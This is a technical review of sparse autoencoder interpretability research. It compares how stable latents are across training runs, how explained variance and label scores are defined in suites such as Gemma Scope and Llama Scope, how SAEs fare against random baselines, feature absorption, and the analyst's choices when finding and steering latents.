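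They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 73% of latents for one model and 69% for the other had a match above 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. Principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data, mostly gave no common directions.

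Peng and colleagues also explain the disappearance of general latents differently. In one case, SAEs got worse at detecting words that begin with "a" as they grew, because more specific latents for "ab" or "as" replaced the general one. The general latent came back at the largest widths. This dip in detection disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest ones, which suggests that too tight a limit on active latents causes at least some of the splitting that researchers had attributed to width.

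The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because both results can be true of the same set of SAEs. Peng and colleagues found that most latents in small dictionaries reappeared in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contained many latents missing from smaller ones. It is less clear whether the 70% figure holds for Gemma Scope or Llama Scope, which describe activations token by token inside models that generate text.

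### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

A comparison of two runs shows how many latents they share, but not whether a given latent is likely to appear in a third. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated this for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For latent $i$ in one run, the reappearance rate is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \cos\!\left(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

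where $\mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in the $k$-th of the other runs. The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a latent with a match in 76 of the 95 runs has a rate of 0.8.

The average rate was about 0.75. This isn't directly comparable with the 42% from Paulo and Belrose, who studied a different model, used an MLP instead of the residual stream, had twice as many latents and included the encoder in their test. But the two studies agree on the general pattern. Roughly half of the GPT-2 latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while 8% to 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Gerasimov and colleagues call these groups stable and unstable.

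Deleting stable latents from the SAE's code damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than deleting unstable ones. This was true even though the team deleted four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of the labels for stable latents, which more often describe phrases and grammatical constructions.

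This is reassuring for anyone who wants a dictionary to capture most of what a model does, but less so for someone studying one rare latent. Deleting a latent that is active on one token in a thousand will hardly change an average over all tokens, even if it matters on the tokens where it is active. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared runs on three small models, the least active latents, which together had 10% of the total weight, accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch between runs.

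Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable latents had disappeared, or whether each run had used different directions to represent the same region of activation space. Suppose one run has latents along the three axes of a three-dimensional region, and another has a latent pointing equally along all three, at (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Its similarity to each axis is 0.58, so it has no match at the 0.7 threshold, even though it lies entirely within the region the first run covers.

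The results fit this explanation. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs. The team reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, while latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding in a small region is therefore enough to make latents unstable, though the team acknowledges that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in GPT-2 has the same cause.

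The shared region is also large. By the team's measure, the unstable latents occupy the equivalent of 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Agreement between two runs on a region that large is much weaker than agreement on a specific latent. The region also can't replace latent 6159 in a research paper's citation, because Neuronpedia has no page for the region.

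### Stability has a price

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with other types of SAE at about the same sparsity. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations under several limits on the number of active latents.

| Type of SAE | Average L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
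| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The better a type of SAE in the table reconstructs activations, the less stable it is across training runs. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty are the most reproducible, as Paulo and Belrose had found, but they reconstruct activations worst. The public suites use forms of TopK or JumpReLU, which reconstruct better but are less stable.

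As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents in the TopK SAEs fell at first, then levelled off at around 8%. Width had no consistent effect. Quadrupling it reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M. The finding that wider dictionaries overlap less may therefore not hold for other models and layers.

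In the team's own TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which had 16,384 latents, between 0.5% and 4% of latents were unstable at the three layers tested. Although these SAEs are not part of Gemma Scope, the result gives some reason to expect that a rerun of Gemma Scope would be closer to the original than the GPT-2 figures suggest.

As a control, the team trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those latents were stable, but many still got good scores for their labels, so the problem was visible in the reappearance rate but not in the label scores.

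### Reporting stability and improving it

Several groups want developers to aim for consistency between runs. According to Suvorikova and colleagues, Song and colleagues argue that it should be a main criterion for judging SAEs, and Jin and colleagues train for it directly. Gerasimov and colleagues describe other proposals, such as tying each direction to examples in the training data, or training on text written by the language model itself. They tried the first method, which its inventors had tested on vision models, but could not get competitive reconstructions.

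They propose pooling the latents from several runs and dropping any that has a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool. They then keep the 16,384 that reappear most often and train the resulting SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens. The pooled dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. On SAEBench, it did slightly better at detecting concepts with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and at matching its labels (0.850 against 0.818). It did slightly worse on two tests that involve deleting latents to change what a classifier detects.

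Pooling avoids the trade-off in the table, but it requires training several dictionaries to publish one. The brief final training also made some of the chosen latents less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction. Replacing an existing suite's dictionary with a pooled one would also change the latent numbering, so addresses in older papers would not carry over.

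A suite's makers could instead leave the dictionary as it is and publish a reappearance rate for each latent next to its label. A few repeat runs would separate latents that nearly always reappear from those that almost never do, but would not measure the rate precisely. With ten repeats, the measured rate for a latent whose true rate is 0.75 would typically be within about 0.14 of that value. Ten repeats of one 131,072-latent dictionary for Llama 8B would take a single data-centre GPU about two months, which is a lot of compute for a university group but little for the companies that train whole suites.

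Gemma Scope 2 includes some of the files needed to compare training runs, because McDougall and colleagues released extra seeds for one setting per group of dictionaries. Their paper evaluates reconstruction, how often latents are active, and how well labels fit, but it does not compare the seeds with one another.

Such a comparison would be worth making because the GPT-2 results may not carry over. HierarchicalTopK, which resembles the Matryoshka training used for Gemma Scope 2, cut the share of unstable latents from 9.8% to 2.8%. If Matryoshka training has a similar effect, Gemma Scope 2 could be noticeably more reproducible than its predecessor, though researchers can use the extra seeds to test this only at the settings that have them.

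## Do quality scores and labels mean the same thing from suite to suite?

Quality scores and labels don't reliably mean the same thing from suite to suite. Two suites can both report explained variance but calculate it differently, and an interpretability score can be a correlation, a grade out of five or a share of correct answers. There is also some evidence that SAEs with random parts can come close to fully trained ones on several of these measures, and that a label can fit most of a latent's examples but still be wrong about what the latent detects.

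### Two formulas for explained variance

Both Gemma Scope papers report FVU. Subtracting it from 1 gives the explained variance, where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean activation:

$$\text{EV}_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}$$

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, the paper behind the OpenMOSS suite, use the same name for a different quantity. They divide the error by the squared length of the activation itself:

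$$\text{EV}_{\text{norm}} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

The average squared length of the activations equals their variance plus the squared length of their mean. If the average squared length is 100 and the variance is 40, the squared length of the mean is 60. An SAE with an average squared error of 10 then has an explained variance of $1 - 10/40 = 0.75$ by the Gemma Scope formula and $1 - 10/100 = 0.90$ by the Llama Scope formula.

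The gap is larger for bad SAEs. An SAE with no active latents could output the mean activation through its decoder bias, giving an error of 40. It would score 0 by the first formula and 0.60 by the second, although it explains nothing about how activations differ. Converting between the two scores requires the ratio of variance to average squared length at that site, which is 0.4 in this example and can differ at another layer.

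He et al. define explained variance for a single activation, so the score for a set of activations also depends on when the averaging is done. For example, two activations might have squared lengths of 20 and 180, each with an error of 10. Dividing the average error by the average squared length and subtracting the result from 1 gives an explained variance of 0.90. Calculating the explained variance of each activation first and then averaging gives 0.72.

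The evaluation code may not match the published equation, so a strict comparison requires checking the code in OpenMOSS's repository or, better, running one script on both suites.

The choice of formula may explain part of a disagreement between the two papers. In Gemma Scope, FVU was about the same at every site and delta loss was worst on the residual stream. He and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs generally did best on both explained variance and delta loss. If the mean makes up more of Llama's residual stream than of its sublayer outputs, dividing by squared length would raise explained variance more for the residual-stream SAEs. But it can't explain the reversal in delta loss, because delta loss uses neither formula.

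The suites were also tested on different text. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens from Google's private text, about 2 million tokens, while He and colleagues used 50 million held-out tokens from SlimPajama. Passage length affects the scores too. In Gemma Scope, reconstruction error starts close to zero and rises rapidly over the first few tokens of a text, so shorter passages have lower average error. On documents of 8,192 tokens, the Llama Scope SAEs had 12% more error over the last 1,024 tokens than on their training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55.

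### Four ways to grade a latent

Interpretability scores vary even more, because the suites' makers tested different things.

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues reprinted two studies of 131K-wide SAEs at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. In one, people judged how interpretable the latents were. The other scored labels by correlation, using the same simulation test as Cunningham and colleagues. Neither study found much difference between JumpReLU SAEs and two other types.

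He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 20 passages on which a latent was most active and had it describe the latent and grade it from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). Of the 768 latents graded, half came from ReLU SAEs trained for comparison. The other 384 came from three of the suite's 256 dictionaries, all on the residual stream at the narrower width. A manual check of some of the latents found about 10% uninterpretable. They acknowledge that grading only the top passages may miss what a latent does when it is weakly active.

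For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues replaced human raters with a classification test. A language model sees some passages on which the latent is active and some on which it isn't, and writes an explanation. It then receives the explanation with a shuffled list of passages and has to pick out the active ones. EleutherAI's detection score works similarly. Korznikov and colleagues, who follow EleutherAI's method, test each latent on 50 passages that activate it at varying strengths and 50 random passages that don't, and report the share that the model classifies correctly, which would be 0.5 by guessing.

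These tests can give very different results for the same latent. Suppose that in a sample of 100 passages, a latent has a value of 10 on 20 passages about Einstein, 2 on 30 about other physics, and 0 on the remaining 50. Its label is "mentions of Einstein", and the judge applies the label perfectly.

| Test | What the judge does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grade (Llama Scope) | Looks for a pattern in the 20 strongest passages | 5 out of 5 |
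| Simulation (Gemma Scope) | Predicts 10 for Einstein and 0 for everything else | Correlation of 0.97 |
| Detection (EleutherAI, Gemma Scope 2) | Picks out the Einstein passages as active | 0.70 correct |

The label does not describe 30 of the 50 passages on which the latent is active. GPT-4o would never receive those passages, and they hardly affect the correlation because the latent's values on them are small. Only the detection score counts them fully.

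Detection has its own weakness because it uses equal numbers of active and inactive passages. Suppose a label scores 0.90, with the same error rate on both kinds, and the latent is active on one passage in a thousand. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the label would match 90 of the 100 active ones, but also 9,990 inactive ones. Fewer than 1% of the matching passages would activate the latent. So even when a label has a high detection score, a researcher can't assume the latent is active whenever the label fits.

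Gemma Scope 2, by McDougall and colleagues, repeats almost word for word the first Gemma Scope paper's statement that there is "no consensus" on a reliable metric for SAE quality. Both papers cite the same three studies as evidence of the debate.

### SAEBench as a common test

SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, ICML 2025) is the main attempt to fix this. It runs every SAE through the same code, measuring how reconstructions change a model's predictions and testing what individual latents can do. Its authors include McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda from the Gemma Scope teams, and Johnny Lin, who helped build the Gemma Scope demo on Neuronpedia.

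Its sparse probing test looks for latents that separate texts with some property from texts without it. The properties include a person's profession, the sentiment of a review, the language of a text and the topic of a news story. The test ranks latents by the same difference in averages that Kantamneni and colleagues used, but trains the classifier on only the top one. Another version uses five latents to check whether a small group does better.

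The causal editing test, called RAVEL, changes one fact and checks that related facts stay the same. The SAE encodes the token "Paris", and a trained mask selects which latent values to replace with those from "Tokyo". After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

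Scores on these tests can be compared between SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, but not across layers. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs of one type on two layers of Gemma 2 2B, with the same width and L0. Single-latent probing accuracy rose from 0.72 at layer 12 to 0.81 at layer 19, while the causal editing score fell from 0.72 to 0.51. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts intact, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. Even a fully trained SAE did little better than that at layer 19. Comparing a Gemma Scope score from one layer with a Llama Scope score from another would mix up differences between models, layers and dictionaries.

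SAEBench has somewhat influenced which SAEs people use. Korznikov and colleagues tested JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, among others, partly because both score well on it. (BatchTopK is a form of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens.) They then asked whether a good score is evidence that an SAE has learned anything about the model.

### How well can random parts score?

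A psychologist who wants to know whether a multiple-choice exam measures knowledge can have someone fill it in at random. Korznikov and colleagues did something similar with three crippled versions of each SAE:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps its random starting directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- The *frozen encoder* keeps its random starting weights, so training can adjust each latent's threshold and decoder direction but not the direction it responds to.
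- The *soft-frozen decoder* can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 on Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. The table gives averages of three runs for the BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. Explained variance here uses the mean, as in Gemma Scope.

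| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Guessing, or no edit | 0 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |

On the detection test, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, so good scores on current metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

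The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. The main comparison uses the best crippled version for each test: the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen one for causal editing. No single version comes close to the trained SAE on every test. Across the layers, models and SAE types in the full results, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three runs of each version, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equal. Still, an SAE with random decoder directions gets most of the way from guessing (0.5) to the trained score on probing, so a suite's reported score of 0.72 doesn't show much without a baseline.

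The baselines are also not fully random. The frozen decoder in the table used random directions drawn to follow the spread of real activations. In the soft-frozen decoder, a direction at the 0.8 similarity limit has 64% of its squared length fixed by its starting point and 36% free. The free part can point towards any feature, giving the latent a similarity of up to about 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. This shows that the latents can't match the feature closely, but they could still learn something about it. When the team raised the limit to 0.95, leaving about 10% of the squared length free, explained variance fell to 0.691 but probing fell only to 0.637 and causal editing to 0.681.

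Labels and probes depend on the encoder, which determines when a latent is active. The frozen-decoder and soft-frozen SAEs both have fully trained encoders, so their good scores on those tests are less surprising. The frozen-encoder SAE is the fairer control for labels, and it did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on the detection test, so its average was at most 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. Training evidently improves the labels, but some latents with random triggers still get convincing ones, which is a reason not to treat one good label as a discovery.

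Korznikov and colleagues suggest that trained SAEs may not move far from their random starting points. After 5% of training in one JumpReLU run, explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions had barely moved. However, their SAEs were trained on only 500 million tokens. Gemma Scope's were trained on 8 to 32 times as many, so its latents may have moved further. The result may be more relevant to Qwen-Scope, which used about as much text as they did.

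### Equal reconstruction, unequal recovery

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so their width and sparsity matched the data.

When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

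Explained variance was about the same for a dictionary that found 43% of the features and one that found 7%, so researchers can't use it to decide which dictionary to trust. The result doesn't show that the TopK suites are better than Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU. On real activations, the crippled TopK SAEs were as competitive as the other crippled types, and Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's advantage came from the artificial setup. The features in that setup were also independent of one another, unlike those in real text. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

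### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues summarise the result as showing that SAEs find interpretable latents even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. Gerasimov and colleagues got a similar result with their randomised copy of GPT-2.

Latents from a random transformer can get sensible labels because the model still gives different tokens different activations, and the text going into it has all its usual patterns. A latent that responds to the word "court" will be active on passages about law, and a labeller who sees those passages will write a sensible label. The label describes the text correctly but doesn't show that the model has learned a concept of law or uses one. Good labels from a trained model could partly arise the same way,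 so a suite's label scores would be more informative alongside scores from a randomised copy of its model.

### Exceptions that the label leaves out

A label can also be right about most of a latent's activity but miss a systematic exception. One cause is feature absorption, a term used by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues in *A is for Absorption* (2025). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for words that start with "s" that doesn't fire on "short" because another latent represents that word.

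Every "short" starts with "s", so a faithful code would activate both a general latent for the initial "s" and a latent for the word, but the sparsity penalty discourages this. Suppose the activation for "short" is $(1,\ 1)$, where the first number represents the initial "s" and the second the word, and the penalty is $\lambda$ per active latent. Two latents with directions $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$ reconstruct it exactly, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. One latent with direction $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ and a value of 1.41 reconstructs it just as well, with a penalty of $\lambda$. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that has absorbed the initial "s", and the general latent does not activate on that word.

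The general latent still responds to "snake", "sand" and "silver", so a language model would label it "words that start with s". The detection test would probably not expose the mistake, because that would take an inactive passage in which "short" or another absorbed word is the only one starting with "s". If one inactive passage in a thousand is like that, a random sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including one, and a single such passage would lower the score by only 0.01.

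The exceptions can matter a lot in practice. Someone who monitors a latent labelled "requests for medical advice" would want to know if it doesn't activate on requests about one common drug because that drug has its own latent. To find such gaps, one has to start from the label and look for text where the latent should be active but isn't. None of the four tests in the suites' papers does this deliberately.

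### Do "reasoning" latents track reasoning?

Ma and colleagues looked for failures among latents that seem to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find these latents by comparing their activity on step-by-step solutions with their activity on ordinary text. But written reasoning also has a distinctive vocabulary, so a latent for the word "wait" would easily pass as one that represents reasoning.

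They give a theoretical reason why an SAE might prefer the word to the reasoning. Their simplified activation has a cue of size $a$ along one direction, and a varied part of average size $b$ spread over $k - 1$ other directions, which represents the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. The SAE has a latent for every direction and an L1 penalty with coefficient $\lambda$. The penalty reduces every latent's value by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The expected squared length that survives from the varied part is at most

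$$b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Suppose $a = b = 1$, the varied part is spread over 100 directions, and $\lambda = 0.6$. The cue survives with a value of 0.7. The activation along each of the other directions is typically about 0.1, far below the cutoff of 0.3. Here $u = 3$, so by the formula less than 0.3% of the varied part can survive, even though the two parts were equally large. Ma and colleagues prove a similar bound for TopK, but they present the model only as motivation for their experiments, since it leaves out how real SAEs learn their directions.

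Ma and colleagues ran experiments on 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. Most of the main combinations used Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for the 4B and 12B chat models. The other two used an SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained for a study of reasoning features in a DeepSeek model. Galichin also co-wrote the study with random baselines.

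They then added to the ordinary text a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activate each latent. Between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning latents became significantly more active. These figures include small effects and count the most successful of several ways of inserting the words, which makes a positive result more likely. Even so, between 23% and 66% of the latents in the main experiments showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations).

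Inserted words had little effect on the remaining latents, so Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro up to 20 of these latents per combination. For each latent, Gemini proposed an explanation and then tried to write two kinds of counterexample to the link with reasoning. The first was text containing no reasoning that activated the latent to at least half its highest value on the original reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of a strongly activating solution that kept the meaning but brought the activation below 5% of that highest value. Gemini had ten rounds to find at least three examples of each kind.

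None of the 248 latents in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases like "We are given". Paraphrases that kept the reasoning but stopped the latent from activating are especially strong evidence against a label such as "mathematical reasoning".

The result of zero out of 248 also reflects a strict test. A determined adversary might find three exceptions on each side for almost any latent, including one with an uncontroversial label. The result would be easier to judge alongside a latent for a simpler concept that passed the same ten rounds. The living-room latent in Gemma Scope would fail because it doesn't activate on the French translation, but it still detects the English phrase well. Ma and colleagues have shown that the label "reasoning" is wrong for these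 latents, but "phrases common in worked solutions" might well pass.

They also limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by comparing two kinds of text. Reasoning could be spread over many latents, or one latent could respond to both a stock phrase and some of the reasoning that usually follows it. The word insertions and paraphrases would not rule out either possibility.

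## With the dictionary fixed, what does the analyst still choose?

Two groups can download dictionaries from the same suite and still give opposite answers about the same model. Suppose both want to know whether Gemma 2 2B represents concentrations of substances, such as "5 mg/L", in the residual stream after layer 12. Each group has to pick an SAE, find a latent, decide when it counts as active, and combine its values across tokens into one answer for a passage. A group that also wants to know whether the latent affects what the model writes will probably try steering, and must then choose how much of the latent's direction to add to the activation.

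### Picking an SAE at layer 12

Gemma Scope has SAEs of seven widths at this site, more than at any other in the 2B model. Each width comes in several levels of sparsity. Google's file listings have five SAEs at a width of 65K latents and six each at 262K and one million.

| Width | Average L0 of the released SAEs | Closest to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 65K | 21, 38, 72, 141, 297 | 72 |
| 262K | 11, 21, 36, 67, 121, 243 | 121 |
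| 1M | 19, 26, 58, 73, 107, 207 | 107 |

These three widths give the groups 17 options. If the other four widths have five or six SAEs each, the total is between 37 and 41.

The last column follows the rule behind SAELens's "canonical" defaults. That rule complicates comparisons between widths, because a researcher who compares the default SAEs at 65K and 262K also changes the average L0 from 72 to 121. The 262K SAE with an L0 of 67 would be a better match for the 65K default. Lieberum and colleagues trained the widths from 16K to 524K with matching values of the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$, but used a different range of $\lambda$ for the million-latent SAEs.

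Suppose Group A takes the default 65K SAE, and Group B takes the million-latent SAE with an L0 of 207 for as much detail as possible. Wider SAEs reconstruct activations better at a given L0, but their typical latent is active less often. Lieberum and colleagues also weighted active latents by their effect on the model's next-token prediction, and found that this effect became more diffuse as more latents were active, especially on the residual stream. Group B may therefore find several latents that each account for a small part of the concept's effect, where Group A finds one.

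### Is there a right L0?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) that an SAE trained with an incorrect L0 learns incorrect features. If they are right, an analyst may not be able to choose L0 by purpose alone, as one would choose a microscope's magnification. A very low L0 could produce incorrect features by making the SAE merge concepts that usually occur together, such as numbers and units of concentration, to save an active latent.

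If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, the six SAEs at a width of 262K differ in how well they represent the same features, and some have latents with wrong directions. Training fixes those directions, so users can't correct them by changing a threshold and can only load a different SAE.

Google recommended an L0 near 100 by default for the first Gemma Scope suite, but in its card for Gemma Scope 2, it recommends 30 to 60 and describes 60 to 150 as "large". The two suites have different training objectives, so both recommendations could be correct. Google's cards do not include a test that would show whether either recommendation is right.

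### Finding the latent

Group A searches the labels on Neuronpedia and finds latent 58394, labeled "high numerical values or concentrations in scientific data". GPT-4o-mini wrote this label, and the latent's page shows no score for it. The label also covers both high numbers and concentrations. If the latent responds to any large number in a scientific paper, it is not evidence that the model represents concentrations.

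Group B can't search labels the same way, because Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-1m* covers the SAE with an L0 of 107, not the one with 207. The group instead collects passages with and without concentrations and picks the latent whose average activity differs most between the two sets, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for their probes.

The result then depends on the passages without the concept. If Group B takes those from novels, the top latent may respond to scientific prose rather than to the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models towards them, guards against a related mistake by including test passages that use a related word in a different sense. Group B could similarly include a passage about a student's powers of concentration.

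### When does a latent count as active?

Gemma Scope's SAEs have a built-in cut-off, since JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds its threshold. But a value just above the threshold may have little to do with the concept the latent is meant to represent, so some researchers require a higher value before they count a latent as active. In their tests of supposed reasoning latents, Ma and colleagues counted a latent as active only if it reached at least half its highest known value, and as inactive only if it was below 5% of that value. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 3 and a highest known value of 40, and reaches 12 on some passage. It is active by the SAE's rule, but neither active nor inactive by Ma and colleagues' rules.

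The highest known value also depends on how much text somebody has searched. Neuronpedia ran 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each (about 4.7 million tokens) for the 16K SAE at layer 12, and 24,576 prompts of the same length (about 3.1 million tokens) for the 65K SAE. A latent active on one token in a million would have about five examples in the first sample and three in the second, which is very little to write a label from.

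Wu and colleagues avoid a fixed cut-off by rescaling each concept's scores so that the lowest in the test set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This works for ranking passages but does not help with the two groups' question, because some passage will score 1 even if the latent has nothing to do with concentrations.

### Combining the tokens

An SAE produces a separate code for each token, but the groups want one answer per passage. They could use the last token's code, each feature's highest value on any token, or an average. If they average, they can either encode each token and average the codes, or average the activations and encode the result.

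Suppose a latent with a threshold of 3 has the following encoder outputs on two four-token passages. The first passage mentions a concentration once, and the second has a weaker signal throughout.

| Encoder outputs | Last token | Highest value | Encode, then average | Average, then encode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 8, 1, 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first passage, the average output is 2.5, below the threshold, so averaging before encoding makes the latent inactive. Ranking by the highest value puts the first passage above the second, and the other three rules reverse that order.

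Kantamneni and colleagues provide the best measurement of this choice on Gemma Scope. Their SAE probes beat last-token baselines about nine times as often when the probes used the highest value across tokens as when they used the last token's value. Wu and colleagues also use the highest value.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs that encode single tokens with SAEs that encode the average activation of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. They trained all of these SAEs themselves, on Qwen3.5-9B. One test was to detect backtracking, where a writer drops one plan and tries another, in text with cue words such as "wait" removed. An SAE trained to reconstruct passage averages found 66% of the cases, while both token-level SAEs found fewer than 5%. Because the team trained a separate dictionary for each method, the gain may not carry over to an analyst who feeds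 averaged activations into a Gemma Scope SAE, which was trained only on single-token activations.

### The start token

Gemma puts a special token at the start of every text. Lieberum and colleagues left it out when they trained their SAEs, but a user who runs the model normally still gets an activation for it. Gemma processes text from left to right, so this activation is the same whatever text follows. If a latent has a value of 300 on the start token and never exceeds 40 elsewhere, its highest value on every passage is 300, whether or not the passage contains a concentration.

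That example is invented, but some special tokens do have extreme activations. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they left out the markers that open the user's turn, partly because activations there are much larger. Their reconstruction tests also mask the start token, so the suite's published scores don't measure how well the SAEs handle that token. It is safest to leave the start token out, but readers can't tell whether an analysis did so if the paper doesn't mention it.

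### Text, position and precision

Lieberum and colleagues did measure some of the other conditions that users control. Because delta loss varies with the type of text, two groups that test a latent on different datasets also rely on reconstructions of different quality.

Reconstruction error rises quickly over the first few tokens of a text, then changes differently at each site. For SAEs on attention outputs, it is almost flat after about 100 tokens, while on the residual stream it levels off more slowly. For SAEs on MLP outputs, it peaks at around the tenth token and then falls slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because attention tracks connections across long stretches of text, while MLPs do more local work, such as recognising short phrases. These results are for the middle layer of the 9B model, but other layers, widths and levels of sparsity gave similar curves. Residual-stream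 reconstruction is therefore somewhat better on Neuronpedia's 128-token prompts at layer 12 than it would be late in a long document.

Numerical precision matters much less. Lieberum and colleagues trained every SAE with 32-bit numbers, then tested the SAEs and the language model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that halves the memory they need. The curves of delta loss against L0 hardly changed. If Group A uses 16 bits and Group B uses 32, their averages should therefore be similar, although a latent very close to its threshold could be active for one group and not the other.

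### What happens to the reconstruction error?

If a group changes a latent's value and decodes the new code, the later layers receive an altered reconstruction in place of the original activation. This reconstruction differs from the original because of both the change to the latent and the SAE's ordinary reconstruction error. The group can remove the second difference by adding the error back.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use the decoder without adding the error back. They raise latent $i$ by $s \cdot a_{\max}$, where $a_{\max}$ is the highest value of any latent on the opening words of the prompt and $s$ is a steering factor that sets the strength. Since the decoder is linear, the new activation is

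$$\Phi(\mathbf{x}) = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + s\,a_{\max}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

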